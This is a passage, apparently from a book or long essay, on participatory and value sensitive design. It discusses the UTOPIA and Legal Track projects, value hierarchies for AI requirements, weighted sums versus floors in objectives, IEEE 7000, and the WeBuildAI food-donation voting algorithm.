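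The typographers could also take their findings to their unions. In 1983 the project published requirement specifications for what graphic workers should demand of new technology and work organisation, and local unions used them in bargaining. Under the Swedish act of 1977, a local union could open negotiations on any production issue and see the documents that management relied on. If the two sides had signed a codetermination agreement and disagreed about what it meant, the union's interpretation applied until they settled the dispute, so the union could delay a decision. A complaint about screen size could therefore become a bargaining demand that the union had some power to press, though the employer usually still made the final decision.

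*Aftonbladet* installed a pilot version of the image system and used it in production, and several newspapers tried out TIPS. The supplier ran short of capital before it had finished developing the product for the market. It sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing, which was only half of what UTOPIA had worked on.

Ehn nevertheless calls UTOPIA a success in many ways and blames its failures on the limited resources of small countries, not the model. That explanation is convenient, but he also concedes that even in Scandinavia, ordinary companies did not offer the conditions for such a process. Lundin agrees that the setting was very particular and doubts the project would have happened without its network of government agencies and sympathetic firms. He cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupation to a considerably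 greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. This outcome fits the unions' hopes but is weak evidence for the design method, because Sweden also had stronger unions and different labour laws.

In a critical look back from 2000, Bødker and colleagues write that production did not change in the early 1980s and that work did not really become more rewarding. By their account, production changed later, in the direction the workers had asked for, when unions were weaker and top management had come to want the same thing. This suggests that the workers may well have been right about how to organise the work, but that being right did little to bring about the change.

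### What counts as success

PD researchers judge their projects by different standards from a software company, which would count a product that loses its supplier as a failure. Bossen, Dindler and Iversen, in *Evaluation in participatory design* (2016), name four central aims: mutual learning, empowerment, democracy and workplace quality. In practice, they ask whether the system fits the work better, whether users and designers have learned from each other, and whether the workers have more say than before. Bødker and colleagues accordingly count experience and methods as UTOPIA's main results, ahead of the pilot system. The union's members came to know at least as well as their employers what the new technology could do and what to require of it.

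These are reasonable aims, but an evaluator has to report them separately, because a single verdict of "success" could hide a failure to meet one of them. People can learn a great deal while designing a bad system, and an expert working alone might design a good one that leaves its users as powerless as before.

It can also be unclear whether a result is participatory at all. In *What is a participatory design result?*, Bratteteig and Wagner (2016) ask whether users recognise their own contribution in the finished design. An evaluator can check this simply by asking participants to point to something that is there because of them. If they can't, the reason may be one of the obstacles Bratteteig and Wagner list, which include conflicts that people find hard to voice and real-life complexities that a project can't address.

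PD researchers rarely check systematically whether they have met their aims. Bossen and colleagues searched special journal issues and every Participatory Design Conference paper from 1990 to 2014 for systematic, explicit evaluations. They collected 143 papers and judged 66 relevant. Only 17 evaluated any of the four aims, and the survey compared these using seven questions drawn from evaluation theory. The count would miss informal and unpublished evaluations, so it can't show that the other projects failed. But anyone who claims PD reliably gives workers better tools or more power has few formal studies to cite.

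*Evaluation, sustainability and long-term effects of participatory design projects*, a workshop proposal by Bossen, Dindler and colleagues, suggests that many projects set out to design a technology, prove that a concept works or try out a method, and rarely evaluate what participants gained or what happened in the long run. One exception is *Participants' view on personal gains and PD process* (2014), which asked people in a large healthcare project how they had benefited and how far they had really participated. It concludes that a well-run project can produce most of the benefits that the literature predicts, but that individual benefits are hard to assess. The evidence is what participants reported, which may be too favourable because people who have put months into a project have some reason to think it was worthwhile.

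### Lawyers and document review

Participants can shape the test as well as the product. In *An Uncommon Task*, Fernando Delgado, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy (2022) use archives and interviews with coordinators to reconstruct one such AI case, the Legal Track. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted this yearly exercise from 2006 to 2011, and research teams used it to test programs for finding documents in lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Lawyers traditionally found these documents by reading the whole collection.

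What is relevant in a lawsuit depends on a lawyer's theory of the case, which can change as she reads, so the fixed questions and answer key of a usual search benchmark suit it badly. The track's organisers therefore simulated litigation, with lawyers writing mock complaints and requests for documents. From 2008, teams in the interactive part could spend up to ten hours questioning a senior lawyer, called the topic authority, about what she would count as relevant. Reviewers then judged a sample of the documents, and teams could appeal to the topic authority against judgements they thought were wrong.

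Lawyers thus helped decide what a good score meant. Delgado, Barocas and Levy argue that the simulation turned lawyers and computer scientists into co-designers and helped bring research closer to high-stakes legal practice. The simulation resembles a mock-up session because people act out a realistic task and find out what they mean by "relevant" as they go. Unlike UTOPIA, it produced numbers that outsiders could compare.

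Those scores helped computer-assisted review gain acceptance in court. In 2011 the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack used results from the 2009 exercise to argue that such review could be more accurate than having people read every document, even if people read only about 2% of them. Cormack had led one of the two teams whose results they used. In February 2012 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Andrew Peck, approved computer-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and other courts followed. Vendors now sell document review by large language models, so the old scores are only of historical interest. The procedure is still useful because one can put the same questions to a lawyer and allow the same appeals whatever kind of program is being tested.

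The case also has a gap that a trade unionist would probably notice first. Senior lawyers had the final say on relevance, while junior and contract lawyers earned money from much of the manual reading. The exercise tested whether programs could do that reading well enough to satisfy the people in charge of it, but not whether the junior and contract lawyers would be better off.

### How far the findings reach

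UTOPIA's five union members took part on behalf of unions that, according to Lundin, represented some 120,000 workers. Bødker and colleagues say that the project's last newsletter went to all the members, about 50,000 people, but five is a small number either way. Using so few people in PD is easy to defend when the aim is to find faults in a design. If a typographer can't see a full spread on the screen, he has found a fault, and surveying a thousand more would mainly confirm it. Small numbers are much harder to defend when the question is how common a problem is or whose wishes should prevail. Typographers and journalists disagreed about who should do which parts of the new work, and a mock-up session with typographers alone could not settle that.

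Skilled users may also judge a new tool by how well it continues the old one. Ehn admits that concentrating on traditional skills may hinder revolutionary designs, but he replies that few designs are revolutionary and that people have to master a practice before they can extend it. His argument seems right for page make-up software, but it is less reassuring where a technology might eliminate the craft or bring in users who never learned it, as desktop publishing did.

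*News from Nowhere: Participatory Design in the Scandinavian Workplace* counts interactive mock-ups among the "extractive objects and devices" of participation, and asks why people who wanted to do away with indirect representation produced so many representations. Whoever builds a mock-up does decide what others will react to. PD's best defence is to keep mock-ups cheap and unfinished, so that participants can take them apart.

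Results tied to one workplace are a harder problem. After UTOPIA, researchers from Aarhus worked with a local branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, using standard software that the staff could adapt. They tried to spread what they learned through workshops for everybody, access to prototypes and a newsletter. Bødker and colleagues still conclude that solving problems locally is not enough, because somebody has to deal with consistency and long-term development across the organisation. They doubted that anyone would keep doing this.

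They found product certification a more promising way to reach large numbers of people. TCO, a Swedish confederation of professional employees with 1.3 million members, set requirements for computer equipment and labelled the products that met them. By 2000 more than 100 million people worldwide were using certified computers or screens, most of them unaware that a Swedish union organisation was behind the label. Hardly any of those users took part in the process, so certification lacks the direct participation that distinguishes a mock-up session. But it shows how workers' organisations can turn requirements into a test that a manufacturer on another continent has to pass.

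The most serious objection is that participants may not remain independent of the designers. PD sets out to teach users about technology, so it expects them to change their minds. A typographer who approves of a design after a year in the laboratory may understand it better or may have adopted the designers' view of it, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. Bødker and colleagues admit that they sometimes worked with a group without much concern for its members' relationships in the organisation, and that people can be "seduced by a friendly atmosphere" until questions of power come up. They met an extreme form of the problem in KidStory, a project that designed storytelling tools with schoolchildren, who were used to doing what adults told them. An evaluator can partly guard against this by recording participants' views before the project starts and by having colleagues who took no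 part try the result.

The Scandinavian unions responded by keeping the workers' investigation separate from management's. In 1974 the Swedish State Railway announced that it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR in its repair shops, including one in Örebro. The system would break each repair into tiny instructions, such as going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Each of management's project groups included at least one union representative, but the representatives had little influence. The groups discussed technical details but never the basic question of who would plan the work.

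In March 1976 the local union set up its own group of 14 people, helped by researchers from the DEMOS project. The group concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until there was an agreement on its design and use. The national union backed this, and management officially accepted it. Repair workers then designed most of an alternative, in which everyone would learn the whole repair process and teams would plan their own work. A technical specialist who reviewed the proposals asked for only minor adjustments. Ehn concludes that a union needs to build its own knowledge, in parallel with the employer's project and independently of it.

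Even in Örebro, the outside researchers had some effect on what the workers asked. The union had originally wanted them only to check the timings that the system would assign to each task. During discussions with them, the investigation turned to the bigger question of whether ISA-KLAR would take the skill out of the job. The repair workers may have needed help to see what was at stake, or they may have adopted the researchers' politics. Ehn was one of those researchers, so he is not well placed to say which.

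## Turning values into requirements and an objective for an AI system

Interviews, workshops and mock-up sessions give an evaluator values, reasons and complaints, mostly in people's own words. A value such as privacy is too abstract to test a program against or for a learning algorithm to maximise, so someone has to decide what it requires of the particular system. If the system learns, they also have to decide which requirements to include in its objective and how much weight to give each. People who agree about the values can still disagree about these decisions. In the Dutch debate over shale gas, for example, supporters and opponents of drilling appealed to the same values but disagreed about what those values required in practice.

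### The value hierarchy

Van de Poel's value hierarchy is a way to write such decisions down so that others can dispute them. Values go at the top. Each value has norms below it, which describe what pursuing or respecting it means in a particular setting, and each norm has design requirements below it that are specific enough to test. Delft Design for Values (2018) cites one of his examples, housing for chickens. The value might be animal welfare, a norm might be that each hen has enough room, and a requirement might be a minimum area per hen. A 1999 EU directive set that minimum at 750 square centimetres for one type of cage, somewhat more than a sheet of A4 paper.

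Nobody could work out that number from the idea of animal welfare alone. The lower levels serve the upper ones but don't follow from them logically, and somebody who cares just as much about hens might ask for twice the space or reject cages altogether. The same is true of requirements without numbers. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, uses autonomy as an example. The norms include a command to support users' autonomy and a prohibition on steering their decisions. The requirements are to show users all their options, give information about each and set out the pros and cons. These are sensible, but a farmer who has to read the pros and cons of every irrigation setting may not feel any more autonomous.

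People can also disagree at a higher level, about what the value means. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes three conceptions of privacy and what each would require of a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs a record of who may see what, and a screen where users can change their minds. If privacy means that information goes only where it is appropriate, such as to the doctor but not the employer, the designers must establish those norms beforehand and build them in. An app could pass every test of secrecy and still frustrate a patient who wanted to show her sister last year's readings, because it may already have deleted them.

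An evaluator can check a downward step by looking for a design that would meet the requirement but fail the value. If engineers specify a chemical plant's safety as the lowest possible probability of a fatal accident, the plant could meet that requirement and still injure people. The requirement may be good enough if accident statistics show that fatal and non-fatal accidents rise and fall together in plants of this type. Evidence can settle some disputes about a step, but not whether privacy is really secrecy or control.

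Designers can also use their judgement about what a value requires to resolve a conflict between values. When governments banned CFCs in the 1990s, refrigerator manufacturers needed a new coolant. They first took safety to require one that doesn't burn, which led them to HFC-134a, a powerful greenhouse gas. Greenpeace then persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and the certification body TÜV approved the refrigerator. The requirement had changed from a non-flammable coolant to a low risk of explosion for the whole appliance, and other European manufacturers followed. This was an improvement, but redefining a requirement can also weaken the value behind it, as when a landlord who keeps missing a target for prompt repairs redefines "prompt".

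The hierarchy also works from the bottom up. Van de Poel suggests starting from a requirement and asking what it is for. This direction is more useful for evaluating a finished system that other people built. If the developers can't say why an app deletes records after thirty days, the rule may be pointless, or it may serve a value that nobody has stated.

### Privacy in an AI system

Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, apply the hierarchy to AI and use both VSD and PD to fill it in. They put human dignity at the top, supported by freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life, all from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They place privacy lower because they see it as supporting freedom and equality. Stakeholders work out what these values mean in each setting but do not choose the top of the hierarchy. This partly answers the complaint that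 VSD has no ethical theory, though Aizenberg and van den Hoven accept that other societies may start from other values.

In their example, stakeholders decide that privacy in a system means informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to have one's data erased. Informed consent becomes a requirement for an opt-in, so the system may not process anyone's data without explicit permission. Confidentiality becomes a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compute on data without decrypting them. The designers can specify each requirement further until an engineer knows what to build.

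Aizenberg and van den Hoven want stakeholders to explain every link in the chain. A lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle. The reason for a requirement can determine how to test it. Suppose a person asks for erasure after developers have already trained a model on her data. Deleting her record doesn't undo what the model has learned from it. Deletion is probably enough if stakeholders wanted erasure so that no employee could look her up. But if they wanted the system to stop using information about her altogether, deletion isn't enough, and the developers may have to retrain the model.

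The same three norms might be wrong in other settings. For example, an opt-in would achieve little when resuscitations are filmed. Aizenberg and van den Hoven expect people to disagree about such choices and regard the hierarchy as a way to structure the debate, since a critic can point to one link and propose another.

Some requirements apply to the organisation and not to the program. Aizenberg and van den Hoven imagine a university that wants an algorithm to draw up students' study plans. The algorithm can match courses to a student's specialisation and grades, but a human adviser may also help the student find interests they hadn't considered and offer support in anxious moments. A developer who wrote the objective first would probably include only the matching. Stakeholders who had worked through the hierarchy might let the algorithm do the matching but require the university to keep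 the meetings with advisers.

They might also conclude that no available design meets the important norms. Aizenberg and van den Hoven say the responsible decision is then to reject the AI system. They compare this to the certification standards that a car or a bridge has to meet. The people who reject the system can use the hierarchy to name the norms and rights it would have violated.

### What changes when the system learns

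With conventional software, an engineer can often point to the code that carries out a requirement. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) argues that machine learning causes two problems for VSD. First, people may not understand how a system learns what it learns, so designers have to pay more attention to transparency, explicability and accountability. Second, a system that keeps adapting can lose the values it embodied. For example, a program that sorts job applications can pick up the prejudices of the managers whose choices it learns from.

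One of three proposed changes to VSD is to add an existing set of principles for socially beneficial AI, which serve as norms between values and design requirements. These include protecting a system against people who manipulate its inputs and tailoring explanations to the people who receive them. Designers then derive requirements for their system from the principles. This helps with problems that few patients or tenants are likely to raise in an interview, such as input manipulation. The objection to ready-made lists also applies to these principles.

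Another change is to distinguish values that a design should promote from values that it should respect. An AI system should do some good, and Umbrello and van de Poel use the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health and less poverty, as a source of values to promote. The system must also avoid doing harm. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, which applies their scheme to care robots for older people, treats this as a design constraint, so benefits to most residents would not justify injuring a few. Stakeholders in each setting supply further values.

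Finally, Umbrello and van de Poel extend VSD to the system's whole life, so that developers keep monitoring it for unintended effects and redesign it when necessary. VSD's founders had already recommended continuing to evaluate after release. Continued evaluation matters more when the system keeps learning, and developers can use the hierarchy as the list of what to recheck.

The list of requirements can go out of date. Van de Poel gives the example of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, which people felt intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording. A team that had specified privacy only as rules about recorded data would have found nothing wrong. Monitoring therefore has to include asking people again what matters to them, as well as checking the old requirements.

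These changes help designers decide what kinds of norms to write but don't supply the numbers an objective needs. *Positive AI* (2023) cites a review by Malak Sadek, Rafael Calvo and Céline Mougenot, which found that VSD lacks precise instructions for embedding values. For an AI system, much of the missing instruction is about how to combine several values in one objective.

### Weighted sums and floors

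*Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) describes VSD as embedding values in a design process "as goals and constraints", and notes that much work on AI models has a similar spirit. Both can go into an objective. Suppose that developers have a measure for each value, with scores m₁, m₂ and so on from 0 to 1. They can add the scores up, giving each a weight w that reflects its importance:

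J = Σ wᵢmᵢ

The system, or the version of it, with the highest J wins. Alternatively, they can pick one main measure and maximise it subject to floors, which are minimum scores on the other measures:

mᵢ ≥ τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the lowest acceptable score on value i. A version that scores below τᵢ on any value fails, however well it does on the main measure. Developers can use either form to train a model or to choose between finished versions. They can also have a model learn the objective from participants' choices, but somebody still has to decide what those choices will count towards.

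An invented example shows how much the numbers matter. A housing association wants a tool that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. Tenants and staff have named two values, safety and even treatment. The association measures safety as the share of dangerous faults, such as gas leaks and bare wires, that the tool marks for repair the same day. To measure even treatment, it calculates that share separately for tenants who write fluent English and those who don't, then divides the lower share by the higher. A score of 1 means that the tool serves both groups equally well. The developers offer two versions of the tool.

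| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Even treatment | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| J with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| J with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.845 | 0.871 |
| Floor of 0.80 on even treatment | fails | passes |

Version A wins narrowly if safety has a weight of 0.8 and even treatment 0.2, but version B wins if the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the association instead maximises safety subject to a floor of 0.80 on even treatment, version A falls below the floor and the association chooses version B.

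The weights determine how much even treatment must improve to make up for a loss of safety. Moving from A to B lowers safety by 0.07 and raises even treatment by 0.25. With weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for even treatment, a point of safety is worth four points of even treatment, so even treatment would have to rise by 0.28 to justify the move. The two versions tie when safety has a weight of about 0.78. Probably no one on the tenants' committee has a view on whether the right weight is 0.77 or 0.79, but that difference would decide which tool the association gets.

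People may find the choice easier to discuss in terms of tenants. Suppose that the association receives 1,000 reports of dangerous faults, 125 of them from tenants who don't write fluent English. The scores fit the following outcome:

| Dangerous faults missed | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent writers (875 reports) | 0 | 90 |
| Other tenants (125 reports) | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 120 |

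Every fault that A misses belongs to a tenant who struggles with English, which counts against A. However, B helps only 20 of those tenants and misses 90 faults that A would have caught. Much of B's better score on even treatment comes from serving fluent writers worse. A committee that saw only 0.60 and 0.85 might vote for the floor without realising this. If it knew, it might prefer a different requirement, such as a minimum success rate for each group, which nobody could meet simply by making the better-served group worse off.

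### What each form assumes

A weighted sum makes sense only if people can meaningfully trade points on one scale against points on another. Suppose every serious tool scores at least 0.80 on safety, so the developers stretch the scale so that 0.80 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. Version A's safety score becomes 0.75 and B's becomes 0.40. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A now wins 0.705 to 0.535, although it lost before and neither tool has changed. Asking tenants whether safety should count for "70%" is therefore meaningless unless they know what a point on each scale stands for.

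If the developers avoid exchange rates by only ranking the versions on each value, from best to worst, they still need a rule for combining the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies when values take the place of voters. With at least two values and three versions, no general rule can meet all of these modest conditions: it gives a complete and consistent overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are; it places one version above another if that version ranks higher on every value; the order of two versions doesn't depend on whether a third is available; and no single value always prevails. A weighted sum avoids this problem because it also uses information about how much of one value makes up for a loss in another, but someone has to supply that information.

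People may refuse to say how much of one value they would trade for another. Hardly anyone would name a sum for which they would betray a friend, and someone who did would seem not to understand friendship. A landlord's duty not to leave one group of tenants in danger might be similar. Minimum requirements suit such cases because no gain elsewhere can make up for failing to meet them.

Floors also have a weakness, because they can let a tiny difference outweigh a large one. Suppose the developers produce version C, which scores 0.94 on safety and 0.79 on even treatment. It is far safer than B and nearly as even, and it scores higher overall than both A and B with either set of weights. The floor of 0.80 on even treatment still excludes it, even though the 0.01 shortfall might be only measurement error. If the association also set a floor of 0.95 on safety, none of the three versions would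 pass.

Van de Poel recommends combining the two forms when moral values conflict. The designers first set floors where there are clear moral obligations and discard any design that falls below them. They then look for new designs that do better on several values at once, and only afterward make trade-offs between values among the designs that remain. In the example, the association might keep version A and have staff telephone any tenant whose message the tool can't interpret with confidence. That could catch many of the 50 faults A misses without missing 90 others, but it would take staff time, which neither score includes. If no design passes, the association has to reconsider the floors or decide whether it should have a ranking tool at all.

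### Value dams and flows

VSD has a similar method for handling features, called value dams and flows. Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and Gavin Jancke published it in 2007, after working on a system for sharing code and knowledge inside a large software company, where employees' privacy, anonymity and reputations were at stake. As Van de Poel describes the method, a value dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and designers should usually leave it out. A value flow is a feature that most stakeholders want, and designers should usually include it. Designers remove the dams first and then build on the flows. Miller and her colleagues used the method to choose company policies as well as technical features, and other researchers later used it to rule out heart-implant security measures that patients found objectionable.

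A dam works like a floor, because a feature's popularity with other people can't outweigh the objections to it. But an association sets a floor on how well the system performs, whereas a dam depends on how many people object. Suppose the repair tool could rank requests more accurately by using tenants' rent arrears, but a tenth of tenants strongly object. The developers would drop that input before calculating any scores. A flow is more like a goal with a positive weight. If most tenants want a text message giving their place in the queue, that is a reason to add one, but not a requirement.

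Dams also need a threshold for how many stakeholders must object. Researchers have used a rule of thumb of around 7 to 10%, but how to choose the figure is an open research question. A low threshold protects small groups but lets them veto features that others may need, while a high one could miss the people most at risk. For example, if only 4% of tenants depend on electrical medical equipment at home, all of them could object to a feature without creating a dam. Counting objections within each group as well as across all tenants would help, though it brings back the problem of deciding which groups to count.

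### Who should choose the numbers

In many projects the developers choose weights and floors by default, because they write the code. Development teams seldom involve the people affected in this decision. Developers are the right people to work out what follows from each choice, such as the 90 missed faults. But they won't live in the flats, and they have no special authority to decide how much danger one group of tenants should bear for another.

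The housing association can't simply put the choice to a vote either. Fluent writers send seven-eighths of the reports in the example, and version A catches every dangerous fault they report, so a majority acting in its own interest would choose A. Van de Poel warns of a similar problem with negotiation, which can produce a compromise that suits the most powerful parties and neglects marginalised people or future generations. All the negotiators may accept the result even though it is morally unacceptable.

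It seems reasonable that floors expressing legal or moral obligations should not depend on majority preference, and that the association should have to justify them publicly, including to the people they protect. Where several acceptable versions remain, the tenants who bear the risks seem to have the best claim to decide how to trade one value against another. The association is still answerable for the outcome. Aizenberg and van den Hoven place primary responsibility on whoever introduces an AI system, with the state and democratic institutions overseeing the process and settling disputes that the stakeholders can't.

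Neither tradition can derive this division of labour from its own method. VSD gives moral standing to even treatment, but the figure 0.80 doesn't follow from that. PD requires participants to decide, but it doesn't specify whether that means all tenants equally or those in most danger. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave several such questions open, including who determines the appropriate stakeholders, how to assess whether they agree, and who decides when there have been enough rounds of investigation.

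People don't always have to agree on the numbers. Van de Poel borrows the idea of an overlapping consensus from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people support the same arrangement for different reasons. One tenant may want a floor because she thinks unequal treatment is wrong, and another because his own English is poor. The association can also calculate the result over a range of weights. If one committee member would give safety a weight of 0.5 and another 0.7, both should choose B over A, and they needn't settle the weight. If their weights lie on either side of 0.78, they would choose different options and have to discuss it.

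Van de Poel distinguishes disagreements about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means and how to specify it for the task. Changing the weights addresses only disagreements about importance. For example, a tenant may think that even treatment should mean equal waiting times, including for people who can't use the online form. Giving more weight to a ratio that leaves those people out won't meet her objection.

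The association should set its floors before seeing the scores. Otherwise, anyone who favours version A can argue for a floor of 0.60. If the association later changes a floor, it should record who asked for the change and why.

### The IEEE 7000 standard

Engineers have tried to make this kind of record-keeping routine. In 2021 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) note that VSD's interleaved investigations give innovation teams considerable freedom, but that some teams might want a clearer workflow. Spiekermann and Winkler want each feature of a system to be traceable to the value behind it, and they argue that translating values into features benefits from the logic of risk management.

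Under the standard, an organisation elicits values from selected stakeholders, prioritises them and writes ethical requirements from them. It then translates these into system requirements, considers the risk of failing to meet them and designs the system to control that risk. Each step from values to design must be traceable. For the repair tool, the record might contain the value of even treatment, the tenants' reasons for it, the floor of 0.80 and what staff will do if the tool falls below it. The standard doesn't prescribe how to design a fair algorithm or set the 0.80 floor.

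Some of this is difficult even for a well-meaning organisation. The challenges Spiekermann and Winkler list in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* include integrating ethical requirements with functional ones and deciding who is responsible when a system depends on connected services that are hard to control. If the housing association's tool relies on another company's language model, that company could update the model and change how the tool ranks requests. The association would still have its documented requirements but might be unable to enforce them.

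An auditor certifying an organisation against a process standard can check that it consulted stakeholders, ranked the values and recorded how each requirement came about. Outsiders can then see where a decision was made and challenge it. But the certificate wouldn't show that the organisation chose the right stakeholders or set a defensible floor. A housing association could set the floor at 0.55, document its reasons thoroughly, install version A and still be certified.

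The certificate also would not show that the finished tool treats tenants evenly. Van de Poel writes that no good methods currently exist for validating whether a design embeds the values its designers intended, so an auditor would have little basis for a broader claim. The Swedish union confederation's label for computer screens made a narrower claim that was easier to check, since it certified that the product itself met stated requirements.

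## Letting stakeholders set the objective themselves

The housing association could ask its tenants about weights and floors, but its developers would still write the numbers into the tool. In the late 2010s, two groups of American researchers tried to give the people affected more say. In Pittsburgh, supporters of a food charity trained models of their judgement, and the models voted on where donations should go. On Wikipedia, researchers designed an algorithm themselves after asking volunteer editors what they wanted from it.

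### A model for each participant

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with the charity 412 Food Rescue on an algorithm to recommend recipients for surplus food. The charity collects the food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose an organisation to receive each donation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handled over 100 donations and tended to pick organisations that came easily to mind. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

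The difficult choice was between equity (giving food to the organisations with the greatest need) and efficiency (shorter drives). Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would save volunteers time but favour better-off neighbourhoods.

The 23 participants were three members of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. All but one were white. The people who eat the food had the most at stake, but they did not take part and so had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the service to judge its effects on everyone else. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead.

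The algorithm's factors came from an earlier study of what the charity's stakeholders considered fair. That study was part of a line of work that began with Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. The researchers kept the eight factors that people mentioned most and for which reliable data existed: travel time, the recipient's size, local access to food, income, poverty, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations and the type of food. People had also mentioned how fast an organisation could hand out food, but the researchers didn't include that factor.

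Each participant then spent an hour answering 40 to 50 questions. Each question described two possible recipients, generated at random, and asked which should get the food. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much each factor mattered to that person, using this formula:

μᵢ(x) = βᵢᵀx

Here x is the list of factor values for one possible recipient, βᵢ is the list of person i's weights, and μᵢ(x) is how good a choice that recipient is by i's standards. The T means multiplying each factor by its weight and adding the results. For example, suppose a volunteer's weights are −0.6 for travel time and 0.8 for poverty, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and poverty of 0.3 scores −0.12 + 0.24 = 0.12. A distant pantry with a travel time of 0.7 and poverty of 0.9 scores −0.42 + 0.72 = 0.30, so her model ranks it higher.

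This is a weighted sum, but nobody has to state a weight, because the researchers looked for the weights that best fitted the person's answers. People answer inconsistently, so the model treats each judgement as a random draw from a bell curve centred on μᵢ(x). It predicts that the person will choose two recipients about equally often if their scores are nearly equal, and will almost always choose the higher-scoring one if the scores are far apart.

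Some participants also chose to write their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor directly. They could retrain the first model by answering more questions, and the researchers tested both the trained models and the written rules on 50 new comparisons. Among the 14 people with results for both, the trained models predicted 83% of their choices on average and the written rules 78%. The trained models' accuracy for individuals ranged from 56%, barely better than chance, to 94%. Fifteen participants saw both models without being told which was which, and ten chose the trained one.

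The two methods sometimes drew out different values from the same person. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought of daily operations and favoured short drives. She chose the model trained on her comparisons because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. A man from a recipient organisation chose his written rule, although it predicted his answers less well (76% against 90%), because he believed a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A researcher who offered only one method would have seen only one of each person's answers and might have mistaken it for their settled view.

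### How the models voted

For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combined the rankings. With m options, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last.

Suppose five voters rank three pantries. Three rank them X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X.

| Pantry | Points from the three voters | Points from the two voters | Total |
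|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Z | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Y wins, although a majority put X first. Anyone who thinks a majority should get its way will consider this a mistake. Others may think it right to pass over an option that two of the five voters put last in favour of one that nobody put last. Choosing the Borda count means taking a side in that moral disagreement. The voters' rankings can't settle it, because the same five rankings give X under one rule and Y under another.

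The count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. The two voters give X zero points whether they put it last because it's slightly less convenient or because its clients already have plenty of food.

Z affects the result too, although no one ranks it first. Without Z, X beats Y by three votes to two. This dependence on Z breaks one of Arrow's conditions for combining rankings. In Pittsburgh, a pantry that closed early might no longer be considered for a donation, and removing it could change the order of two others.

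A Borda count can also reward voters for misstating their preferences. If the three voters who prefer X pretend to like Z better than Y, then X gets 6 points, Z gets 5 and Y gets 4, so X wins. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a problem in their system, because each model votes on many donations that its owner can't foresee, but they say this needs to be checked in real use. They chose the Borda count because it is fairly simple and works well with imperfect estimates of what people want.

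They also asked the participants about the Borda method. Several liked that it gave every organisation a score, and some called it democratic. But three had trouble thinking of any alternative, which makes the approval hard to interpret. Showing them a case like the one above, with the majority's choice beside the Borda winner, would have been a better test.

Participants had more influence over how much each group's votes counted. All but one thought the weighting should depend on people's roles. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, and the researchers used these figures. With three staff and six donors, each employee had about eight times as many votes as each donor. The donors mostly agreed that they should have the least say, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

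### What the donation algorithm achieved

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly even, 100 is all to one organisation) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
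| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance in miles | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without longer drives, but that doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. The dispatchers' uneven pattern came largely from habit and memory, so almost any consistent rule might have improved on it. Choosing recipients at random spread the food more evenly than the algorithm did, with a Gini index of 32, although it didn't favour poorer areas. A better comparison would have been an algorithm the developers wrote alone, using the same eight factors. The test also couldn't show whether a volunteer would have turned up for each new route.

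The process also had effects that don't appear in the table. One employee found that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed. Eight participants came to think better of the charity or sympathise more with its difficulties. But one volunteer lost some trust in it when she saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. Her reaction is useful evidence of a disagreement that existed before the models were built.

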